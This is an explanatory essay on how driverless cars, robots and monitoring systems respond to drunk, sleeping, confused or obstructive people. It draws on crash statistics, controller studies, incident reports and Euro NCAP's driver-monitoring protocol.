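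Whether a car should allow for drunk pedestrians therefore depends on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. So many of the pedestrians killed on American roads are drunk that it is hard to call a drunk pedestrian at night unforeseeable. The same is true of a child running outside a school at half past eight. A designer can vary the assumed limits on pedestrians' speed by place and hour, so that the car expects faster movement outside a bar at closing time than outside a library. If the limits were widened everywhere, the car would be unable to move through a town.

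### Robots that freeze and cars that probe

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this failure the frozen robot problem. As a robot predicts further ahead, the area each person might occupy grows, until these areas cover the whole floor and no route looks safe. In two seconds, somebody who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of 113 square metres, more than twice the floor area of the room where Lu and colleagues tested their robot.

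Requiring a lower chance of collision has the same effect, because an uncertain prediction assigns almost every place some small probability that the person will be there. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between safety and the robot's ability to get anything done. They add that even "absolute safety" would be absolute only within the model.

One approach is to learn more about the other person. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026), published in November, describes a controller for merging and for junctions without signals. The controller represents the other driver's character as a number on a scale from cooperative to aggressive. It keeps an estimate of that number and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.

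The controller predicts the safety margin between the two cars, averages the worst 5 percent of its predictions, and requires this average to exceed

basic margin + κ × variance

where κ sets how much extra caution uncertainty brings. If the basic margin were 1 metre and κ were 2 metres, a variance of 1 would demand a margin of 3 metres and a variance of 0.25 would demand 1.5. The rule is soft, so the controller can break it at a cost when no plan satisfies it.

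The plan also penalizes uncertainty about the other driver, which favors actions that reveal how that driver responds. In one simulated junction, the car starts with almost no information about the other driver's character. A little over a second in, it edges forward, and the other driver's response suggests that they are more likely to be aggressive. The car has crossed the junction by 5.5 seconds. As the estimate becomes more certain, both the penalty and the extra margin shrink, so the car stops probing without a separate instruction.

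Wang and colleagues compared their controller with four others, running each one 500 times in each of two settings, a merge and a junction. Theirs completed the merge in 94.6 percent of runs and crossed the junction in 93.2 percent, with collisions in 1.2 and 1.4 percent. The runner-up had collisions in 1.4 and 1.6 percent and finished sooner in both settings. That is a difference of one collision per setting, far too few to show which controller is safer. The advantage over the weakest controller, which collided in 3.2 and 3.8 percent of runs, is more convincing.

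A second set of tests removed parts of the controller:

| Version | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, but margin does not adapt | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 s |
| Full controller | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 s |

The fixed margin was the safest, but about 13 percent of its runs ended in neither success nor a collision, which looks like freezing, compared with about 6 percent for the full controller. The full controller was also two seconds faster, but it had nearly twice as many collisions. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the collisions are, and on a real road most people would probably choose the fixed margin.

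The assumption that a driver's character stays the same throughout an encounter can fail when the driver is drunk or drowsy. A driver who is asleep from the start does not react when the car edges forward. On a scale from cooperative to aggressive, that looks aggressive, so the car would probably give way, which is the right response even though it has misread him. But if a drowsy driver slows to make room and then nods off, the car will have already classified him as cooperative and reduced its margin, and it plans as though its uncertainty about him can only fall.

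Letting old observations fade, as Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter does, would help when a driver's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues tested only two vehicles at a time and leave changing driver behaviour to future work. Until someone has tested that, a sensible restriction is to probe another driver's reactions only from positions where the car can still stop if that driver does nothing.

### Crashes that other people start

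In June, Waymo (2026) reported on the 220 million driverless miles its cars had traveled through March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries and 93 percent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes those that a reckless driver or an unsteady pedestrian caused.

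These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, covers an earlier 50 million driverless miles. It found a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

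In this study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers were, even though a car that brakes every time a pedestrian stumbles might be expected to be hit more often. Good braking helps a car avoid hitting the one in front more than it helps it avoid being hit from behind, which fits the difference between the 91 and 40 percent figures.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes across all the companies that report to the American government. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars were standing still in 65 percent of the crashes in which another vehicle sideswiped them, compared with 6 percent for human drivers.

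A car that brakes abruptly could make other drivers more likely to hit it from behind, and Jang's ratio would then make the car look better than it is. Jang notes that driverless cars were no more likely than others to be stationary in rear-end crashes, and takes this as a sign that their driving style doesn't cause these crashes. That is fairly weak evidence, because a driver behind can hit a car that is still slowing down.

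Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes over six months. The Waymo was not moving in 24 of them and was hit from behind by another vehicle in 7 more. But individual crashes suggest that a car's attempt to avoid a collision sometimes contributes to one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a car in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes when a dog entered the road, and was then hit from behind by another vehicle. In Palo Alto, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. If the Waymo had kept going, the cyclist might have passed safely behind it.

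Slowing down does very little to protect against some drivers. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report on a crash in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and came at a Waymo head-on, on the wrong side of the road. The Waymo began to slow, and the SUV pushed it backwards into a streetlight. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in the same city two months earlier. A driver hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and ran into a Waymo with two passengers, both of whom reported injuries.

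Braking reduces the force of a head-on crash but leaves the car in the other driver's path. Steering onto the shoulder or into an empty lane may be better, if the car has time to check that nobody is there. A planner that always slows down when uncertain will find this option less often than one that compares several manoeuvres.

### When stopping is the wrong answer

When a driverless car can no longer continue safely, it enters a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over or stopping where it is. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of cases where this went badly. In San Francisco, robotaxis repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses and trams, and about ten stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach. During a storm in Austin, several cars partly blocked traffic when they pulled over, including on a ramp. After a shooting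 there in 2026 that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a driverless car stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance until first responders moved the car by hand.

The survey collects only failures, so it cannot show how often stopping goes wrong. Stopping reduces the risk from the car's own movement, but a common reason it fails in these cases is that other vehicles, such as an ambulance in a narrow street, cannot get around the stationary car.

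A police officer directing traffic can also appear erratic. He stands in the middle of a junction, where pedestrians rarely stand, and waves his arms. If a car models only ordinary pedestrians, its predictions will become less certain and it will slow to a halt, perhaps just as he is waving it out of the way. The car needs to be able to recognise him, and he needs a way to move it if it doesn't. Tandon and colleagues recommend software that can interpret gestures and spoken instructions, backed up by remote human guidance.

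Texas introduced rules in June that require licences and emergency response plans for driverless fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. It said such scenes are not rare edge cases, told developers to focus on fixing the fault, and called them to meetings by the end of the month to explain how they would do so.

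Pulling over can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The dragging happened when the car moved again after its sudden stop, though Tandon and colleagues blame the stop itself in one passage. Pulling over was a reasonable routine for a minor side impact, but it did terrible harm here because the car had lost track of a person it had just hit and acted on a confident but mistaken assessment of the crash. The survey also notes that the full facts of the dragging were not disclosed at first, which made it harder for others to learn from the crash.

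In Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped almost immediately after the impact. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. After a collision with a person, a car should stay where it is until it or a human has good evidence that nobody is underneath. On a fast road, traffic from behind makes it dangerous to stay put, as the deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia showed, so the car should move sooner if nobody on foot was involved.

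### People who obstruct or attack robots

The people discussed so far mean no harm, but some people obstruct machines on purpose. This is easy to do when a machine always gives way.

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić et al., 2015) describes how children abused a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall. When somebody blocked its way, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and turned round if they didn't. Some children kept blocking it, called it names, and occasionally kicked or punched it. The researchers used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely, with groups of children and no adults nearby as the main warning signs. They combined this model with a simulation of how people move around the mall. When the predicted risk was high, the robot headed for taller people, who were probably adults.

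In the mall trials, this reduced the abuse. The robot succeeded by leaving before a crowd formed, without having to threaten anybody or work out any child's motives. But the trials covered only one robot in one mall, and a car in a traffic lane has far fewer places to go.

In theory, a car that always yields should also encourage people to step in front of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which pedestrians hold back partly because a human driver might not stop. If they are sure the car will stop, they have much less reason to wait. The Boltzmann model also predicts this, because if a dependable robotaxi removes the danger, the time saved can make stepping out worth more than waiting. A sober person who trusts the brakes then steps out in front of the car, just like the drunk man who misjudges the distance.

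It is less clear how often this happens on real streets. Some of it would be welcome, since pedestrians would spend less time waiting for cars, but it becomes a problem when somebody uses it to trap a passenger.

One possible remedy is for the car to identify hostile people and treat them differently. *Responses to vulnerable road user's adversarial behavior* (Khamis, Tong and Burns, 2024), a patent assigned to General Motors, describes software that grades the risk from a pedestrian as none, low or high. The grade depends on how the person crosses, including who has right of way and how long they take, and on how their gestures and sounds compare with known patterns of hostility. The car then acts according to the grade.

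A patent describes a method without showing that it works. Slow crossing is a particularly doubtful sign, because people who are old, drunk or disabled also take a long time to cross, and a confused man may shout. A mistaken high grade does little damage if it makes the car lock its doors or alert a remote worker, but it could kill the pedestrian if it makes the car brake later or edge towards him.

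A car should brake for anybody in its path, whatever their motive. Occasionally refusing to yield would deter people from blocking it only if they noticed the threat and weighed it up. A drunk man, a small child or a person with dementia would step out anyway, and they would be the ones the car hit. To protect its passengers, the car can instead keep enough space in front to steer out, reverse if the road behind is clear, and, like the robot in the mall, leave before people have surrounded it.

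## Warning people and calling for help

A car that brakes for a drunk man in the road can also sound its horn and alert other people, such as the drivers behind it, a remote assistant or an ambulance service. A warning is useful only if the recipient can notice it and act on it in time, and an impaired person is often the least able to do so.

### When a horn can help

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph sounds its horn and brakes at 6 m/s² at the same moment. It needs 15 metres to stop. A pedestrian who takes 1.5 seconds to hear the horn and get out of the way will escape if the car is at least 13.4 metres away when the horn sounds. But if the car is more than 15 metres away, it will stop before reaching her even if she doesn't move. So the horn changes the outcome only if the car is between 13.4 and 15 metres away.

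| Time the person needs to get clear | Distances at which the horn matters, dry road | Distances at which the horn matters, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10.4 to 15.0 m | 11.9 to 30.0 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 13.4 to 15.0 m | 16.7 to 30.0 m |
| 2 seconds | 14.8 to 15.0 m | 20.8 to 30.0 m |
| 3 seconds | None | 26.7 to 30.0 m |

The slippery road halves the car's braking to 3 m/s². On a dry road, the horn doesn't help a drunk man who needs three seconds to respond, because by then the car has either stopped or hit him. A horn helps much more when braking is weak, as on ice or in a loaded lorry.

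If the car sounded its horn without braking, the pedestrian who needs 1.5 seconds would escape only if the car was at least 20 metres away. Braking gives people more time to respond to the horn and also protects those who don't.

While the man is still swaying at the kerb, it is probably better for a car to slow down and make a short, quiet sound than to use its horn. Honking that early would give him more time, but most people in his position would stay put anyway, and the horn might startle some of them into the road.

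### Signals that people have to understand

| Signal | What the person has to do | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing early | See the car and notice its speed falling | Anyone looking elsewhere, or who judges mainly by distance |
| Horn | Hear it and work out what it refers to | Deaf people, people wearing headphones |
| Coloured or moving lights | See them and know the code | Blind people, children, visitors, anyone confused |
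| Written display | See it, read it and know the language | Small children, people with poor sight |
| Speech | Hear a whole sentence and understand it | Deaf people, people with dementia, anyone with only a second or two |

Researchers have tested lights and displays mostly in simulators. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019), 28 people wearing a virtual-reality headset watched cars approach and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The cars had extra brake lights on the front, a moving strip of light, a smile or the word WALK. When a car was yielding, people felt safe for more of the time if it showed any of the four signals. They found the word the least ambiguous, but it wouldn't help children who are too young to read.

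People can also trust a display too much. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a walk-in simulator. In two of the crossings, the display came on but the car didn't stop. The first time this happened, 35 percent of them walked into the road.

Neither experiment was designed to test people who were drunk, very young or living with dementia, so the evidence about the people who most need a warning is indirect. That evidence is still fairly discouraging. About a third of people in a simulator followed a false signal into the road, and a drunk man who has noticed only the bright green light on the bumper is unlikely to do better.

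Another problem is that several people may see the same display. A car that shows WALK to a woman on the left may also be showing it to a boy on the right, whom it hasn't detected. It also can't guarantee that the car in the next lane will stop. A display should therefore describe what the car is doing, such as stopping, and should come on only once the car is slowing. The car should brake as hard as it would without a display.

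### Motion used to persuade

A planner can use a car's motion to signal to other drivers and influence them, without their having to read anything. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, describe a car that tries to get another driver to give way at a junction. In their model, a driver is either a leader, who expects the other car to yield and goes ahead, or a follower, who allows for the worst the other car might do and yields. The car estimates the other driver's role from how they move, then looks for a path that would turn a leader into a follower.

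In the simulations, both cars started about 20 metres from the junction at around 9 mph. When the automated car could respond to the other driver but not influence them, it never arrived first in 1,000 runs against a leader. When it planned to persuade the other driver, it arrived first in 87.8 percent of runs, and there were no collisions.

In the study by He and colleagues, the other driver was a program with a set probability of changing role when the car's movements suggested it should. The lowest probability tested was 30 percent. If the program gets a new chance at each step, that gives it an 83 percent chance of giving way within five steps. The study did not test a probability of zero, which is what a sleeping driver would have.

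Their planner does have a useful safeguard that keeps the predicted chance of coming too close under 2 percent. When the car assumed that a leader had a 98 percent chance of responding, it still arrived first in 78.9 percent of runs. At 95 percent, it gave way every time. So the planner stops trying to persuade a driver once it estimates that the chance of no response is much above 2 percent.

The safeguard works only if the car includes sleeping and drunk drivers in that estimate. Drunk drivers make about one in 1,800 American trips, far too few to cross the limit, but a single swerve could raise the probability that a driver is drunk well above 2 percent. In the paper, the car's assumption stays fixed however oddly the other driver behaves. A designer could replace it with the model confidence that the car already tracks.

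Speeding up towards a junction to make a point is safe only if somebody notices, whereas slowing down early is also a signal and is safe either way.

### Passengers who do not wake up

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep during a six-minute Waymo ride home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant spoke to him repeatedly through the car's speakers, got no answer and finally called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

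*Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a July 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, shows that sleeping passengers prompt emergency calls often enough for responders in Austin to refer to these cases as "sleepers". The city recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. Robotaxi companies don't publish their own figures.

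A taxi driver can shake a passenger awake, but a remote assistant has only a voice and the interior cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require a 911 call. When the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told the city council that these calls use a lot of resources and that only about 3 percent end with a trip to hospital.

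At that rate, about three of Austin's 99 sleepers went to hospital. If an unnecessary response costs $1,000 (an invented figure), the city spent about $32,000 on false alarms for each person who needed a hospital. That could well be worth paying if no cheaper method would find the same people, but a tap on the shoulder would show that most of the other 96 didn't need a hospital.

Robotaxis have had this problem almost since the service began. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes a letter from San Francisco officials about three 911 calls in a couple of months for passengers in Cruise cars who turned out to be asleep.

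Passers-by can't easily help either. In InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo*, a man shook a car with a sleeping passenger inside while a recorded voice and a brief alarm played. He said he reached a live assistant, who wouldn't unlock the doors. The assistant was probably right to refuse, since a sleeping passenger could easily be robbed or attacked.

Calling emergency services is sometimes clearly justified. In December, a Waymo in San Francisco detected "unusual activity", and the assistant who checked on the passenger found that she was giving birth and called 911.

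Waymo has a team of specialised agents in the United States who deal with first responders, and Zoox gives passengers an emergency button. Neither helps much with someone who is unconscious. Fire chiefs want every company to use the same procedure for opening doors and reaching an assistant. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, argues that companies have little incentive to solve such problems while local governments bear the cost.

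A city could charge companies for each unnecessary call, but an assistant that takes the charge into account may delay calling for a passenger with a real emergency. A small fee on every ride would pay for the same ambulances without discouraging calls, though it would give companies less reason to reduce false alarms.

### An escalation sequence

A better procedure would wake most sleepers with little effort and quickly call an ambulance for the few who need one. The sequence below combines steps that companies already take with illustrative ones, and all of the waiting times are illustrative.

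| Step | Wait before moving on | When to stop | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up the lights and announce the stop | From one minute before arrival | The passenger answers or gets ready to leave | Illustrative |
| Play a recorded voice and an alarm | One minute | The passenger wakes and confirms they are all right | Reported in Los Angeles |
| A live assistant speaks and looks through the camera | One minute | As above | Reported practice |
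| Call 911 immediately if breathing is absent, slow or impossible to see, or if there is vomit or an injury | None | Responders take over | The call is reported practice, but this list of signs is illustrative |
| If breathing looks normal, send a company attendant to knock and then shake the passenger, while the assistant keeps watching | Five minutes | The passenger wakes and can say where they are | Illustrative |
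| Call 911 and describe exactly what the assistant has observed | None | Responders take over | The call is reported practice |

The whole sequence takes about seven minutes after arrival. In Kasendar's case, nearly an hour passed, which was too long a delay even for a nap and would have been far too long for a heart attack.

If attendants had woken 80 percent of the passengers in Austin who didn't need a hospital, the 99 calls would have fallen to about 22, and about one in seven would have led to a hospital trip instead of one in 33. The drawback is a delay of up to five minutes for anyone who is seriously ill but seems to be breathing normally. Someone with alcohol poisoning or a head injury can look peacefully asleep, so the assistant has to keep watching and the wait has to be short. A company without an attendant nearby should skip sending one.

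A microphone might pick up breathing that a camera misses. According to its *Fully autonomous FAQs*, Waymo uses cabin cameras to help in emergencies and to check that passengers follow the rules, but records audio only when a passenger speaks to support. A reasonable compromise would be to let the assistant listen without recording after a passenger doesn't answer.

### The people who answer

Calling for help only works if someone is free to answer. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that in March about 70 Waymo assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

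That may be enough on an ordinary night, when cars with sleeping passengers need help independently of one another, but it works badly when many cars need help for the same reason. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left more than a thousand Waymos stuck for at least a few minutes, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, and a 911 operator waited 53 minutes on the company's hotline. If 70 assistants spent five minutes on each of 1,000 cars, the last car would wait about 70 minutes for help.

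Remote assistants usually advise the car instead of steering it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, gives Waymo's average one-way delay as 150 milliseconds to its American assistants and 250 to those in the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly 7 metres during a round trip to the Philippines, not counting the time the assistant takes to think. The car therefore can't wait for advice about a man who has just stepped off the kerb, though it can when it is parked with a sleeping passenger inside.

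Assistants also make mistakes. The report describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars' record with confused or erratic people depends on human help.

Emergency crews sometimes need to reach a car's remote assistant. On the night of the mass shooting in Austin in March, four or five Waymos blocked a corridor firefighters had set up for ambulances. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters tried hand signals for several minutes, even as the traffic light changed repeatedly, and the cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. Reaching an assistant had taken up to three minutes on earlier occasions. In San Francisco, officers complained that they had to put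 their heads inside the car to talk to an assistant.

California now requires driverless car companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials can also order driverless cars to leave an area within two minutes. A similar time limit for responding to unresponsive passengers would be easy to write, and companies would have to publish their waiting times to show that they met it.

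### Alerts in care

Fall detectors for older people have a worse version of the problem that sleeping passengers pose. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012), Bagalà, Becker and colleagues tested 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods detected 57 percent of the falls, a far lower share than in earlier tests with simulated falls. Over one day of monitoring three people, each method raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

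Even the lowest figure is one false alarm per person per day. Someone who falls twice a year would set off about 365 false alarms and at most two real ones, so fewer than 1 in 180 would be real. Detectors have probably improved since 2012, but they would need to improve a lot before a care worker could treat every alarm as a fall.

A common remedy is for the device to ask the wearer if they are all right and call for help only if they don't answer. This works well when someone has just dropped the device. A person with dementia may not understand the question, or may answer yes while lying on the floor with a broken hip, so their device should also check whether they have got up.

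More alarms don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. Bed alarms sound when a patient gets out of bed, but a patient who is going to fall has often fallen by the time a nurse arrives. *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients* (Shorr, Chandler and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial with 27,672 patients on 16 hospital units. Staff on half of the units received training and support in using the alarms. They used them on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 on the other units, but falls did not become significantly less common.

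Wandering usually leaves more time to alert someone. In *Reducing Dangerous Nighttime Events in Persons with Dementia by Using a Nighttime Monitoring System*, Rowe, Kelly and colleagues (2009) followed 53 people with dementia and their caregivers for a year. Those with a system that alerted the caregiver when they got up at night were 85 percent less likely to be injured or leave home unattended. The trial was small, but the result makes sense because the caregiver was in the same house and could get to the door first.

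Suppose a man who lives with a robot wants to go out at two in the morning, and his daughter lives forty minutes away. If the robot wakes her every time he gets up, she will soon mute it. It could start by turning on a light and telling him the time, which may be enough to send him back to bed. If he stays by the door for two minutes, it could phone his daughter so she can talk to him. If he goes out and doesn't come back within five minutes, it could alert a neighbour who has agreed to help. These times are illustrative and should be much shorter in freezing weather or if the home is beside a main road.

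### Reporting people to the police

The strongest reason for a robotaxi to report a dangerous driver is that other people are at risk and perhaps no one else has seen the driver. If the robotaxi detects a car going the wrong way on a motorway, a prompt call could save several lives, and most people would expect a human driver to make that call.

Reporting drivers on weaker evidence could produce many false reports, because a fleet of robotaxis observes so many drivers. Suppose each of Waymo's roughly 1.5 million monthly rides in California passes 200 other cars. That makes 300 million observations, about 167,000 of them of drunk drivers if the driver is drunk on one trip in 1,800. If the software detected a tenth of those and wrongly flagged one sober driver in 1,000, it would produce about 17,000 correct reports and 300,000 false ones each month. If it wrongly flagged only one sober driver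 in 100,000, about 85 percent of its reports would be correct, but no detector of erratic driving described so far has a false-alarm rate anywhere near that low.

A human should check the video before anyone calls the police. The caller should give the car's description and location, and specific facts about the driving, such as that the car has crossed the centre line three times in a mile.

Automatic reporting intrudes on people's privacy even when it is accurate. People on the street never agreed to have a taxi company assess how they walk or drive, and a fleet that sends its assessments to the police is a surveillance system, whatever its purpose. The company could limit the intrusion by deleting the footage of everyone it doesn't report.

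Passengers have more of a relationship with the company, but they can be surprised too. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from a driverless taxi. Waymo disabled the car and alerted the police.

There was a good case for acting, because people on the pavement may be unable to tell a toy gun from a real one and could panic or shoot back. But a police officer may be unable to tell either, so a call about guns can put the teenagers in more danger than the toys put anyone else. If an assistant has reason to think that the guns are toys and the passengers are children, it should tell the dispatcher so first. When nobody is in immediate danger, it may be better to call a parent. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* mentions that the company may contact the parent or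 guardian of a passenger with a teen account if there is an incident.

People in distress face a similar risk. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States records signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. Citizen Portal's *Austin residents, advocates press council to pass "Safe to Call" protections* reports that supporters at an April council meeting described arrests and deportations after routine emergency calls. A 911 call about a nap could have the same consequences for a passenger at risk of arrest or deportation.

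Some cities can send someone other than police to certain calls. *A Community Response Approach to Mental Health and Substance Abuse Crises Reduced Crime* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) studied a Denver program that sends health workers instead. Reports of the minor crimes the program targeted fell by 34 percent, with no detectable change in more serious crimes. The study measured crime, so it gives only indirect evidence that the people in crisis were better off.

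If the person can answer, the machine or its assistant should ask whether they want help before warning others or calling for it. When reporting the man who stumbles and waves, the caller should describe what they see and hear without guessing at the cause. A dispatcher can consider a stroke if told that he is unsteady, waving and slurring his words, but may send a police car or nobody if told that he is drunk.

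## When the impaired person is at the controls

When the woman on the motorway closes her eyes, her car has to detect that she is asleep, try to wake her and, if that fails, stop. A similar problem comes up every few minutes in a powered wheelchair whose user can steer but doesn't always notice the walls.

### How a car judges its driver

Most driver monitoring systems use a small infrared camera mounted near the steering wheel or the mirror and software that tracks the driver's eyelids, gaze and head. Some also track steering and the car's position in its lane.

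Distraction is the easiest state to detect, because the direction of someone's gaze is mostly visible. In 2022 AAA, the American motoring organisation, compared two cars that monitored the driver with a camera and two that only sensed hands on the wheel. When a driver looked down with both hands off the wheel, the cars with cameras warned them about 50 seconds sooner on average. But no camera can detect that a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

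The classic measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the share of time, over a minute or so, that the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupils. Other signs are slow blinks, nodding and late steering corrections. To train the software, researchers need to know how sleepy a driver really was, so they usually ask the driver. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, drivers rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

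A detector's accuracy can drop sharply when it monitors someone it wasn't trained on. *Heart Rate Variability for Classification of Alert Versus Sleep Deprived Drivers in Real Road Driving Conditions* (Persson, Jonasson and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to detect sleepiness from the heartbeats of 86 drivers. The best program separated alert drivers from sleepy ones with 85 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 44 percent when it sorted drivers it hadn't trained on into three levels of sleepiness, where random guessing would give about 33 percent. Eyelids are a more direct sign of sleepiness than heartbeats, but any detector in a new car has to work on a driver it wasn't trained on.

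In *The Contribution of Medical Conditions to Passenger Vehicle Crashes* (2009), NHTSA attributed only 1.3 percent of the crashes it examined to a medical emergency, most often a seizure or a blackout. A camera can't tell a stroke from a faint, but the car should stop in either case, so the software checks whether the driver has stopped responding. This works less well for a seizure, because the driver may move a great deal. The car may also have to ignore the accelerator if the driver's foot has stiffened on it.

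Alcohol is the hardest to infer, since sober people also squint, stare and drift. In *Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction* (2023), Koch, Maritsch and colleagues had 30 people drive a simulator sober and after drinking, and trained software on recordings of their eyes and heads. Its AUC was 0.88 for detecting any drinking and 0.79 for detecting blood alcohol above 0.05 grams per decilitre. If the software's scores follow normal distributions, a threshold that caught half of the drivers above 0.05 would also flag about one in eight of the others. *Estimating Blood Alcohol Level Through Facial Features for Driver Impairment Assessment* (Keshtkaran, von Berg and colleagues, 2024) sorted 60 simulator drivers into three levels of intoxication with about 75 percent accuracy.

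Glare and potholes on real roads would probably lower these scores. Because few drivers are drunk, such a detector would flag far too many sober ones to justify immobilising cars, but it might well justify braking a fraction of a second earlier.

### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them stars, has chosen earlier braking as its response. It can't ban a car, but manufacturers compete for its ratings. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026, version 1.2 of July) offers up to 25 points for driver monitoring. The protocol separates states that a driver can end immediately, such as looking at a phone, from those that only rest or time can end.

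| Driver's state | Euro NCAP's definition | Response that earns points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | Warning, more sensitive assistance | 5 |
| Short distractions | Glances away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 | Warning, more sensitive assistance | 5 |
| Phone use | Repeated glances at a phone | Warning, more sensitive assistance | 5 |
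| Drowsiness | Above 7 on the Karolinska scale, or an equivalent | Warning or suggested rest stop, more sensitive assistance | 2 |
| Alcohol or drugs | The manufacturer's own method | Warning of any kind, more sensitive assistance | 2 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | Urgent warning, then more sensitive assistance or automatic steering and spacing | 2 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | As for microsleep | 2 |
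| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | Controlled stop | 2 |

Monitoring has to be on at the start of every journey, and a single quick push of a button must not switch it off. Most warnings combine something visible with a sound or vibration, and the warning for sleep has to feel more urgent than the one for distraction. When a driver looks at a mirror or the speedometer, the manufacturer gets points only for making the car readier to intervene, not for warning the driver. This sensibly avoids nagging people for driving properly. If the car also intervenes, it may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first.

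More sensitive assistance starts the collision warning or automatic braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. At 80 km/h, the car covers 4.4 metres in that time. A car that would otherwise hit a stationary vehicle at 26 km/h just stops in time if it brakes 0.2 seconds earlier at 6 m/s². When only the warning comes earlier, the benefit depends on the driver. The extra 0.2 seconds is easily enough to offset the typical slowing in the earlier sleep-loss experiment, but it doesn't help a driver who lapses.

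The driver can't turn the sensitivity back down. It returns to normal at the end of the journey, or earlier if the system detects that the driver is fit again. This limits the harm from a false alarm, since a sober driver misclassified as drunk only has to put up with a slightly more sensitive car for a while.

Suppose the woman on the motorway is doing 70 mph when her eyes close. After 3 seconds and 94 metres, the car should classify her as asleep and sound the urgent warning. After 6 seconds, it can treat her as unresponsive and begin a different warning. The controlled stop has to start within the next 5 seconds, by which time she has travelled 344 metres. Braking gently at 2 m/s² takes another 245 metres, so the whole sequence covers nearly 600 metres.

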